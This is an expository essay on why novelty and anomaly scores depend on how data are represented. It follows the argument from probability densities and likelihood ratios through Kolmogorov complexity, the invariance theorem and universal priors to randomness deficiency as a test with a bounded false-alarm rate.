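# Description length and universal priors as measures of novelty that do not depend on representation

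## Why novelty scores depend on how data are written down

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation belongs with a collection of earlier ones. Much of it runs in the background. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, mention software that checks card payments for abnormally expensive purchases and login records for attempts from a strange device in a distant country. The task is also called anomaly, outlier or out-of-distribution detection. Some writers distinguish between these terms (if the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a new breed of cat is a novelty), but the methods are essentially the same.

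Examples of abnormal data are usually missing or too few to cover every kind of abnormality, so a novelty detector has to work from a model built on a sample of normal data. It gives each observation a novelty score, which is higher the more unusual the observation, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, an engineer scores the normal sample and picks the value that only a small share of it, say 5 per cent, exceeds. That share is the false-alarm rate. With a higher rate, the detector catches more real anomalies, which suits medical diagnosis or fraud detection. A monitoring system that handles millions of events a day needs a low rate, because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

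Most novelty scores in use change when the same data are expressed in other units, coordinates or features, and they can change enough to alter whether an observation counts as novel. Theory developed by Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s suggests instead counting the bits needed to describe the observation, where any computer program can serve as a description. Any given computable rewriting of the data changes this count by no more than a fixed number of bits. Whether that is good enough depends on how large the fixed number is and on who chooses the computer.

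### Density and its units

Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so the usual novelty score uses probability density, which is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when an observation has several coordinates. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) proposed treating an input as novel when its density under a model of the normal data is low. In practice, most people use the negative logarithm of the density, which gives higher scores to lower densities without changing how inputs rank by novelty.

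Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre, and the side x has probability density 2x, so larger cubes are more common. One inspector records the side of each cube, another the area of a face, x², and a third the volume, x³. All three records hold the same information, since any one of these figures determines the other two. Two of the cubes have sides of 0.1 and 0.9 centimetres.

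| What the inspector records | Density at side 0.1 | Density at side 0.9 | Which cube looks more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | the small one |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Volume, x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 | the large one |

The factory is the same in every row. Cubes with sides between 0.89 and 0.91 cm make up 3.6 per cent of its output, whatever the inspectors record. But that interval is 0.02 cm wide when measured by side and about 0.049 cubic centimetres wide when measured by volume, so switching from side to volume lowers the density from 1.8 to 0.74. Cubes with sides between 0.09 and 0.11 cm make up only 0.4 per cent of output, but their volumes span just 0.0006 cubic centimetres, so the same switch raises their density more than thirtyfold.

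The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If z is an invertible function of x, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|.

For the volume, dz/dx is 3x², so the new density is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which falls as x grows, whereas the old density rose. With several coordinates, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative. It is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume near the point.

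Setting the threshold carefully does not remove the disagreement. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the inspector of sides flags every cube with a side below 0.447, and the inspector of volumes flags every cube with a side above 0.894. Both have exactly the intended false-alarm rate, but they flag no cube in common. There are infinitely many ways to mark off 80 per cent of the output as normal. The density rule picks the smallest such region, and which region is smallest depends on whether the cubes are recorded by side or by volume.

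The effect also occurs with real images. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, took 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and calculated how the score changes when the file stores hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. The shifts ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, a spread of 1.58, and each image has 3,072 dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier found average scores of 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which is a gap of 1.07. The shifts within one dataset therefore varied by more than the difference between the two datasets' averages, so changing the colour format could well change which images are judged novel.

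*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a starker example. The normal data follow a bell curve, and the transformation replaces each value with the share of the distribution below it, which makes the normal data uniform. The anomalies are still at the high end of the scale, but the density there is no lower than anywhere else, so a search for low-density regions fails to find them.

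### Any ranking at all

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the house numbers a higher density than it gave CIFAR-10 itself, so the house numbers looked less novel than the kind of images it had trained on. Several researchers blamed bad density estimates. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) asked what would happen if the estimate were perfect.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether an observation counts as novel should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They argue by analogy with classification. A picture of a dog shows a dog whether the file holds pixel values or JPEG coefficients, and with enough data a classifier could learn the right label from either. They accept that a good representation helps when data are scarce, but claim that its influence should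 fade as data accumulate. This seems right if novelty is a property of the event and not of the file that records it.

Density violates the principle badly. Le Lan and Dinh prove in their Proposition 1 that if a density p is positive everywhere on a convex space, and s is any continuous function that stays above some positive number, then some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the density at every point equal to s. The change replaces the last coordinate with the running integral of p/s and leaves the others as they are. This stretches the space by a factor of p/s, and dividing p by that factor gives s. The cubes are an example, with p = 2x and s = 2/(3x), so that the integral of p/s is x³. Anyone who wants a particular ranking can therefore choose an s that gives it and then construct coordinates in which the density equals s.

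Another test, typicality, also depends on the coordinates. It flags an observation whose log density is far above or below the average, because in many dimensions nearly all draws from a bell curve lie well away from its peak. But some coordinates make the density uniform, as the face area did for the cubes. Every observation then has exactly the average log density, so the test never flags anything.

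Many models already map their data onto a standard bell curve, but agreeing to use only coordinates with that property would still leave novelty scores dependent on the choice of coordinates in two or more dimensions. Proposition 2 shows that for any inlier and any outlier, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

The proof first spreads the data evenly over a cube. It then stretches the cube, if necessary, until a ball centred midway between the two points fits inside and contains them both. Next, it twists the ball by half a turn at the radius where the points sit, tapering to no turn at the surface. This swaps the points and preserves volume, so the data stay evenly spread. Undoing the first two steps restores the bell curve, with the two points in each other's places. This method does not work on a line, because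 a continuous, invertible map of a line either keeps the order of points or reverses it. The only such maps that preserve the distribution are the identity and a single reflection.

These are existence proofs, and nobody has to use contrived coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh say that practitioners rarely alter features this way. But the default formats come from camera sensors, tone processing and downsampling, which nobody tuned with novelty in mind, and hue-saturation-value is an ordinary way to store a colour. *Machine Learning* (2025), a general review, treats the negative result as settled.

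### Ratios, and the background they need

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) had already identified the source of this problem in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. A density is always defined relative to a reference distribution, so what counts as anomalous depends on the reference as well as on the threshold. Many popular algorithms implicitly use a uniform reference. Ruff and colleagues likewise observe that common methods implicitly assume anomalies are equally likely everywhere.

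*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if out-of-distribution data are uniformly distributed, no detector does better than one that scores novelty by low density. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used. For example, cubes with uniformly distributed side lengths do not have uniformly distributed volumes.

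The remedy is to make the reference explicit as a background distribution q and score each observation x by the ratio p(x)/q(x), with low ratios counting as novel. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same stretch factor, which cancels in the ratio. For example, if the background for the cubes is uniform in side length, then q = 1 everywhere, and the ratios are 0.2 for the small cube and 1.8 for the large one. In terms of volume, p becomes 6.67 for the small cube and 0.74 for the large one, while q becomes 33.3 and 0.41, so the ratios are still 0.2 and 1.8.

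But an inspector who prefers a background that is uniform in *volume* gets ratios of 6.67 and 0.74 in every coordinate system. Each inspector can recover the old verdict by picking the matching background q. The result now depends on an arbitrary choice of background instead of an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which was easy to overlook. People can at least argue about the background. Le Lan and Dinh count this as progress, and describe the background as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Some guess seems unavoidable, and they point to parallel work by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who showed that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

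A good guess at the background model can greatly improve novelty scores. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), the normal images were pictures of clothing, the novel images were handwritten digits, and the background model was trained on perturbed copies of the clothing pictures. Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn novel item scores as more novel than a randomly drawn normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Plain density gave 0.091, meaning it usually ranked clothing as more novel than digits, while the ratio of the two models' densities gave 0.996.

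However, the perturbation behind that success overwrote random pixels with values drawn uniformly from the pixel range, and Dauncey and colleagues note that this reintroduces the dependence on representation. Although the ratio is invariant once q is fixed, the procedure for constructing q was not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, also points out that the user still has to discover the background statistics of the data and train a second model on them.

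Dauncey and colleagues prefer a method that uses no background. They score an observation by the size of the gradient of the log density with respect to the trained model's parameters. The stretch factor does not depend on the parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. They caution, however, that the parameters themselves often encode assumptions about which data points are close together, and these assumptions remain.

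### Codes and probabilities

The discussion so far concerned continuous data. A computer stores finite strings of symbols, and each string has an actual probability, which renaming cannot change. If "navy" has probability 0.09 in a register of car colours, so does its French translation. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not carry over directly to such data, but they add that the way outcomes are grouped does matter. Suppose half the cars in the register are grey, 14 per cent are red, and four shades of blue have 9 per cent each. A navy car is then more novel than a red one. If the blues are merged into a single entry with 36 per cent, the red car becomes more novel.

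The cubes fit the same pattern once the inspectors round their figures. If one inspector rounds sides to a millionth of a centimetre and another rounds volumes to a millionth of a cubic centimetre, they group the cubes into different cells, and the cell probabilities rank the two cubes in opposite orders. If both instead re-encode the same rounded record, they agree. For discrete data, then, choosing a representation reduces to choosing what to record, though one must still choose a background distribution for the records.

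It is easier to see what a universal background could be if one thinks of distributions as codes. A code assigns to each outcome a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. Since messages run codewords together without punctuation, the useful codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. MacKay (2003) has a standard example with four symbols:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
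|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

If a, b, c and d are encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, the message acdbac becomes 0110111100110. A reader can split this string into codewords in only one way, working from left to right without looking ahead. The shorter code 0, 1, 00 and 11 is ambiguous because it encodes both acdbac and cabdca as 000111000.

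The Kraft inequality sets the limit on how short codewords can be. A prefix code with lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

A codeword of length l rules out every longer string that begins with it, which is a fraction 2^(−l) of all long strings. Two codewords of a prefix code can never rule out the same string, so the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Conversely, if the lengths satisfy the inequality, one can assign codewords from shortest to longest without running out of strings. MacKay compares this to shopping on a budget of 1, where shorter codewords cost more. The fractions for the code in the table are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, while those for the ambiguous code add up to 1.5.

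Numbers that are at least zero and add up to at most 1 can be treated as probabilities, so every prefix code defines a distribution, P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the code length of x. If the sum is less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Conversely, every distribution P has a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits. In the table, the lengths equal −log₂ P(x) without rounding, and the average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives all four symbols equal lengths. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* treats this correspondence as its most important observation and ignores the rounding, which adds at most one bit for an entire sequence. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same correspondence to interpret a measure of complexity as a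 prior probability.

The novelty score log₂(Q(x)/P(x)), which is the logarithm of the invariant ratio, equals the length of x under the code for normal data minus its length under the background code. If the table is the code for normal data and the background code uses 2 bits for every symbol, a scores −1, b scores 0, and c and d score +1. A positive score means that the background code describes the observation in fewer bits than the code for normal data does.

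A background code must be chosen before the data are seen, because anyone can design a code that gives a known observation a length of one bit. Practitioners have used ready-made file compressors as background codes, but each compressor exploits some regularities and misses others. A universal background would have to do nearly as well as the best of them on every observation. For each computable distribution, it would give every observation at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. Its code lengths would then exceed those of any computable code by at most a constant number of bits, whatever the observation.

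A general-purpose programming language is the obvious choice of code for describing data. If every valid program has to end with a halt instruction, no program is the beginning of another, so the programs form a prefix code and the Kraft inequality applies. The code length of a string x is then the length of the shortest program that prints it, which is its Kolmogorov complexity.

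## Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Prefix machines are idealised computers whose programs form a prefix code. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes such a machine with three tapes, for program, working memory and output. The machine reads the program tape bit by bit in one direction only, and a run succeeds if the machine halts just after reading the program's last bit. If the machine could detect the blank tape after a program, the blank would act as a third symbol that is not counted in the program's length.

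Some prefix machines are universal, meaning that they can run the programs of every other prefix machine. To build one, list all prefix machines in order as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. The universal machine U first reads a number i, written in a code that marks its own end, and then treats the remaining bits exactly as Tᵢ would. In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

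where |p| is the length of p in bits. U is then the reference machine. If the working tape already holds another string y at the start, the shortest length is the conditional complexity, K(x given y). A novelty score that compares two code lengths can use K(x) as the length under the background code.

### Zeros and coin tosses

A million tosses of a fair coin, recorded with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, are exactly as likely to produce a string of a million zeros as the irregular string they typically produce. Each string has probability 2^(−1,000,000), so a code based on the coin's probabilities gives both a length of a million bits. Their Kolmogorov complexities, however, are very different. The 16-character (128-bit) Python command print("0"*10**6) produces the zeros, but a record of random tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

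Most strings cannot be compressed much because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A string's complexity is also never much greater than its length, because a program can contain the length and the bits, with instructions to copy the bits out. A simple self-delimiting code encodes the length of a million-bit string in 39 bits, so the string's complexity is at most 1,000,039 bits plus the size of the copying instructions.

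A string can look random and still be simple. The first million binary digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses, but a short program computes them.

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure of complexity independently and with different aims. Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he gave sequences prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. He also discussed how much the results depend on the machine, but proved little rigorously. Kolmogorov, in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), wanted to measure the information in a single object. Probability theory measures information relative to a distribution over alternatives, and he doubted that it made sense to place *War and Peace*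 in a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each. Chaitin, who published his version in 1969, wanted to define randomness. The requirement that programs mark their own end came in the 1970s, mainly from Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin.

### Why K has only upper estimates

In principle, an algorithm can approximate K(x) from above. In round t, it runs the first t programs for t steps each and records the length of the shortest program so far that has printed x and halted. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x and halt. A compressor also gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompression software together form a program for the original file, and a shorter one may exist.

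No program can compute K exactly for every string. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. This second program would consist of a fixed set of instructions plus B, which takes roughly 2 log₂ B bits to write. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 10,000, which takes 27 bits, then a program of 1,027 bits prints a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for instructions of any length, because one can always choose a B larger than the length of the whole program. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that no phrase of up to twenty syllables can describe". That phrase has fewer than twenty syllables and appears to describe the number.

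Chaitin proved a related limit on mathematical proof. Every consistent system of axioms that a computer can work through has a threshold, and the system cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds it. Bédard illustrates this with a guess that the threshold for standard set theory is 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but set theory could not prove this for any of them. So although a short program proves that a string is simple, failing to find one, however long the search, does not prove that a long string is complex.

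### The invariance theorem

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Python and Lisp have different shortest programs for the same string, and a language could have a one-character command for any string its designer chose. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters.

Let U and V be two universal prefix machines. Because U is universal, there is a string v such that, for every program q, U prints on v followed by q whatever V prints on q alone. In other words, v is an interpreter for V, written in the language of U. Now take any string x, and let q be a shortest program for x on V, so that q has length K_V(x). Then v followed by q is a program for x on U. It may not be the shortest, but it shows that

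K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|.

The interpreter does not depend on x, so the same |v| works for every string. In the other direction, an interpreter u that runs U's programs on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. The two interpreters may differ greatly in length. If c is the longer of the two lengths, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

Any such c is a machine constant for the pair. The proof uses a strict sense of "universal", in which U runs V's programs unaltered after a fixed prefix. Bédard describes a machine that is universal only in a looser sense. It can carry out every computation, but it requires programs written as tally marks, so a program of n bits becomes a row of up to about 2^n marks and no constant bounds the difference in length.

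The theorem also covers methods of description that do not resemble programming languages. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) builds on a result by Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré, who described a string x by an invertible map that leaves x in place and moves every other string. A program of fixed length can construct such a map from x, for instance by flipping the last bit of almost all other strings. Another can recover x from the map by trying strings until it finds the one the map does not move. The shortest description of such a map is therefore as long as the shortest program for x, up to a constant.

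*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes Kolmogorov's later view that his and Solomonoff's main discovery was a way to limit the arbitrary choice of language. The choice still matters up to a constant, which Kolmogorov doubted anyone could remove "without explicit arbitrariness", though he expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He accepted that the theory is uninformative about very short strings, and called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100.

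### The universal prior

Instead of looking for the shortest program, one can feed U random bits. Whenever U needs the next bit of its program, toss a fair coin. The probability of supplying a given program p is 2^(−|p|), so the probability that U prints x and halts is

m(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Prefix machines keep this sum finite. If adding any string to the end of a valid program gave another valid program, the sum would be infinite, which was a problem in early versions of the theory. With prefix machines, the Kraft inequality keeps the total over all strings at or below 1. The total is less than 1 because some runs never halt, and one can again assign the missing probability to an outcome that never occurs.

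The distribution m is a universal prior. To see this, take any computable distribution P on strings. There is a prefix machine that turns coin tosses into samples from P, and U has some interpreter t for it. The first |t| tosses spell out t with probability 2^(−|t|), and if they do, U goes on to print x with probability P(x). Therefore

m(x) ≥ 2^(−|t|) P(x) for every x.

Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* credits Levin with proving a bound of this kind for the 1964 prior. The bound makes m a universal background, which no file compressor could be. Compared with any computable distribution P, m loses at most |t| bits of code length on any observation, and |t| is small if P is easy to describe. However, m, like K, is not computable. One can only approximate it, in this case from below, by adding up the programs found so far.

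The coding theorem connects m and K:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for all x. One half is immediate. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so −log₂ m(x) is never more than K(x). The other half is more surprising, since a string might have no short program but so many long ones that together they make it probable. Banerjee sums up why this cannot happen. If k programs of length n print x, then x also has a program of about n − log₂ k bits. With 1,024 programs of 500 bits, for example, there must be one of about 490 bits, plus a constant.

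To construct a code whose lengths match m, a machine runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability of each output. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of ½, the machine assigns x a new codeword whose length is within a bit or two of −log₂ of that total. Each new codeword for x is at least one bit shorter than the last, so the codewords' contributions to the Kraft sum at least double each time, and together they never exceed m(x). The space for codewords therefore never runs out. The last codeword for x has about −log₂ m(x) bits, and it works as a program for x once U has an interpreter for this machine. Hence the code lengths given by shortest programs and by m differ by at most a constant, and 2^(−K(x)) is also a universal prior.

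### Re-encoding the data is changing the machine

Suppose now that someone stores the data differently. Let f be a computable map that turns every string into another string and loses nothing, so that a computer can also undo it. The new complexity of an observation x is K_U(f(x)), and a rearrangement of the definition shows what this is:

K_U(f(x)) = min { |p| : U(p) = f(x) }
= min { |p| : f⁻¹(U(p)) = x }
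= K_W(x),

where W is the machine that runs U and then undoes f. The equality is exact, with no constant left over.

W is also a universal prefix machine. It reads its program as U does, so it has the same valid programs. For any prefix machine T, U has an interpreter t for the machine that runs T and then applies f. On t followed by q, U therefore prints f(T(q)), and W inverts f and prints T(q). So t is an interpreter for T on W.

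Someone who re-encodes the data and keeps the machine therefore gets the same complexities as someone who keeps the data and replaces U with W. This turns the dependence on representation into a dependence on the reference machine, which the invariance theorem bounds. For a given f, |K_U(f(x)) − K_U(x)| is at most a constant, about the length of the longer of two programs, one that applies f and one that undoes it. Kolmogorov already remarked that any computable re-indexing of the objects changes their complexity by at most a constant. For instance, flipping every bit turns a million zeros into a million ones, but it changes no string's complexity by more than the length of the few instructions for flipping.

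Le Lan and Dinh showed that a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two points. A change of machine can likewise exchange the complexities of any two strings x and y. Let W be the machine that runs U and then swaps x and y if either is the output, leaving all other strings alone. Then K_W(x) = K_U(y) and K_W(y) = K_U(x). But if y is a million bits more complex than x on U, an interpreter for W on U must be at least a million bits long, because it turns W's short program for y into a program for U. The length of the interpreter therefore indicates how contrived the change of machine is, whereas density gives no such indication for a change of coordinates.

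The choice of machine can change which of two strings is simpler. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a string that begins with zeros. Most people would expect another zero next, but on what the essay calls a "gruesome" machine, a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than one that stays at zero. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things seen before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

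The re-encoding identity shows how to build such a machine. Let f flip every bit after the thousandth. It turns a thousand zeros followed by 999,000 ones into a million zeros, so the mixed string is as simple on the corresponding W as the all-zero string is on U. Describing f requires little more than specifying the number 1,000. The essay concludes that without a principled reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

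Some changes of machine are not re-encodings. If V runs U's programs but requires an extra 0 in front of each, every string's complexity rises by one bit. A re-encoding cannot do this, because it only exchanges strings and so leaves the lowest complexity unchanged. The uniform rise does not change how strings rank, however, and re-encoding can always reverse the ranking of two particular strings.

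### Before there is a string

The theorem applies to strings and requires f to be computable and lossless. Much of what people call the choice of representation happens before the string exists. Someone decides what to measure, a sensor detects only some differences, and software rounds the readings and discards features that seemed useless. Kolmogorov regarded real objects as infinitely complex. In his example, a map tells us a good deal about a region of the earth's surface, but the microstructure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the ground. Turning a real object into a finite string therefore requires choosing which details to keep.

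For example, no f connects the records of the cube inspectors who rounded sides and volumes, because neither inspector can reconstruct the other's record. A computer can merge the four blues in the register of car colours, but it cannot undo the merge. A map like this merge can raise complexity by at most a constant, because adding the merging instructions to a program for the detailed record gives a program for the coarse one. But it can lower complexity by any amount, because the details it removes may be arbitrarily complex.

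Recording more detail can raise complexity without adding novelty. If a file format kept four more bits of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and these bits were only sensor noise, the complexity of a typical image would rise by about 12,288 bits, but the picture would show nothing new. If a bank's login records leave out the device, an attempt from an unfamiliar device produces the same string as an ordinary one, so the two have the same complexity on every reference machine.

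### Whether the string or the machine comes first

Even for strings, the theorem's guarantee depends on the order in which one chooses the machines and the strings. In the first of two situations that Sterkenburg distinguishes, two people each pick a universal machine and then look at longer and longer strings. The machine constant stays fixed, so the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. If the constant is a million bits, the two complexities can differ by up to 1,000 bits per symbol on a string of 1,000 symbols, which makes the bound useless, but by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol on a string of a billion symbols.

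If the second machine is chosen after the string, the complexities that the two machines assign to that string can differ by any amount. Suppose one person picks a universal machine U and a string x, and a second person then picks another universal machine. To make x simple, the second person can use a machine that prints x on the one-bit program 0 and, on any program that starts with 1, runs the rest as U would. This machine is universal, and it gives x a complexity of one bit while raising every other string's complexity by only one bit. To make x complex, the second person can use a machine that runs U but swaps x with a sufficiently complex string in the output. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the difference "can be literally anything".

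For any two universal machines, a single constant bounds how much the complexity of any string can differ between them. But for a given string, no constant bounds this difference across all pairs of machines. The usual textbook claim that the constant is irrelevant for long enough strings assumes that the machines are chosen before the strings.

Sterkenburg describes a reading of the theory that relies only on what the invariance theorem guarantees and treats complexity as a growth rate. For an endless row of zeros, the complexity of the first t symbols grows no faster than the logarithm of t, because a program needs to specify little more than t. For coin tosses, it almost surely grows in proportion to t. This distinction holds for every universal machine, but it concerns endless sequences. Some authors accept the corollary that the complexity of a single finite string is "meaningless".

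The additive constant in the invariance theorem matters less as strings get longer, but novelty detection mostly deals with single strings of finite length, such as a card payment record of a few hundred bits. An engineer can fix the reference machine before any data arrive, which stops anyone from tailoring it to a particular observation but does not make the constant small.

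## Randomness deficiency: scoring what is simpler than the model expects

Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure novelty. Suppose a sensor normally sends 1,000 random bits a second, like coin tosses. Almost every normal one-second record then has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. When the sensor breaks, it sends only zeros, and the complexity drops to nearly nothing. Treating the most complex records as the most novel would therefore rank the breakdown last. The opposite rule would fail for a sensor that normally sends zeros and sends noise when something is wrong.

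Both sensors come out right if one compares the complexity of a record with its code length under P, the model of normal data. The difference is the randomness deficiency of the record x:

d(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x given P).

Here K(x given P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a reference machine that already holds a description of P. For the noisy sensor, P gives every record a code length of 1,000 bits. A record of zeros has a far shorter program, so its deficiency is nearly 1,000 bits, while a typical noisy record scores about zero. For the quiet sensor, suppose P allows for one second of noise in a million. A noisy record has a code length of 1,020 bits under P, with 1,000 bits to specify the noise and 20 because noise is rare. Its shortest program has about 1,000 bits, so it scores about 20. A record of zeros scores about zero.

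The deficiency is the logarithmic ratio log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) again, with a universal prior as the background Q.

Randomness deficiency also explains why a long run of zeros is evidence against a fair coin, although every other string of that length is just as improbable. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, argue that an improbable event counts against a hypothesis only if it is also simple. About 2^100 events have a complexity of 100 bits or less, and a statistician who would have found any of them striking has to correct for that many chances of seeing one. So they multiply the probability of an event by 2 to the power of its complexity. An event with a complexity of 100 and a probability of 2^(−1000) has a corrected probability of 2^(−900). One with a complexity of 1,000 and a probability of 2^(−2000) has a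 corrected probability of 2^(−1000), so it is slightly stronger evidence. The randomness deficiency is the negative logarithm of the corrected probability.

### Martin-Löf's tests and Levin's

Sources differ on whom to credit for randomness deficiency, mainly because the idea went through several versions. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Kolmogorov originally called an element of a simple finite set random if its complexity was close to the logarithm of the set's size. Per Martin-Löf replaced the element's complexity with its complexity given the set. *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014) credits Martin-Löf with the concept, while Potapov and Kalnishkan (2026) credit Leonid Levin in *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes*.

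Martin-Löf's 1966 paper started from statistical tests. A test in this sense gives each string of n bits a score, such that at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings score above k and a program can list all the strings above any given level. One such test is at least as sensitive as every other, up to a constant. Gács (2021) shows in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that this test is n minus the complexity of the string given n, for a version of complexity in which programs need not mark their own end.

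Levin limited the average of 2^(score) instead of how many strings may score above each level, which leads to the formula with K above. In a letter to Kolmogorov, which *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reproduces, he called his version "much clearer from the philosophical point of view". He also worked out that where Martin-Löf's universal test finds a deviation of m bits, his finds at least m − 2 log₂ m bits, minus a constant. At 100 bits, the gap is therefore at most about 13 bits plus a constant. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, prove that the two kinds of deficiency never differ by more than a logarithmic term.

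### A bound on false alarms

If the data really come from P, a deficiency of k bits or more has a probability of at most 2^(−k). To see why, take any string x with d(x) ≥ k. Rearranging the definition gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) · 2^(−K(x given P)).

The shortest programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the terms 2^(−K(x given P)) add up to at most 1 over all such strings. The total probability of these strings is therefore at most 2^(−k).

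An engineer can therefore set the threshold without scoring a sample of normal data. A threshold of 4.33 bits keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. With a threshold of 20 bits, a system that handles a million events a day will raise at most about one false alarm a day on average.

The bound has no unspecified constant, which is unusual for this theory. The proof requires only that the reference machine's programs form a prefix code, not that the machine is universal. The bound therefore holds on every reference machine, although the choice of machine affects which anomalies the score detects. A machine on which most strings have needlessly long programs gives low scores and misses many anomalies, but it does not raise too many false alarms.

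Scores cannot fall far below zero either, if P is computable. Given P, a program of some fixed length c can decode a code that assigns each x a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. So K(x given P) is at most −log₂ P(x) + c + 1, and the deficiency is at least −c − 1. Normal data therefore nearly always score between −c − 1 and a few bits above zero, however complex they are.

Estimates of K can only fall as the search for short programs continues, so estimates of the deficiency can only rise. More computing time may reveal that a record is anomalous, but it cannot cancel an alarm or prove that a record is normal. Practical detectors replace K with the output length of a compressor.

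### Matching every other test

Statisticians now call a test of Levin's kind an e-test, and its value an e-value. An e-test for P is a nonnegative function E(x) whose average under P is at most 1. It is like a bet against P in which a gambler pays 1 unit and receives E(x) units when x occurs. If P is correct, the gambler does not gain on average, so a payoff of 1,000 is good evidence that P is wrong. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, note that 1/E(x) works as a p-value, the more familiar measure of how surprising a result would be if the hypothesis were true.

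The deficiency gives an e-test with payoff 2^(d(x)). The average payoff under P is the sum over x of P(x) · 2^(−K(x given P))/P(x). P(x) cancels, leaving the sum of 2^(−K(x given P)), which is again at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

This e-test matches every other one that a program can approximate from below, up to a constant factor. Let E be such a test and define Q(x) = P(x)E(x). Since the average of E is at most 1, the values of Q add up to at most 1, so Q is a distribution with perhaps some probability missing. A universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Q gives it. In terms of code length,

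K(x given P) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + c,

and substituting this into the definition of the deficiency gives

d(x) ≥ log₂ E(x) − c.

The constant c does not depend on x and is roughly the length of the shortest program for the test E. If a detector with a 500-bit program gives an observation a score of 2,000 bits, the deficiency is at least about 1,500 bits.

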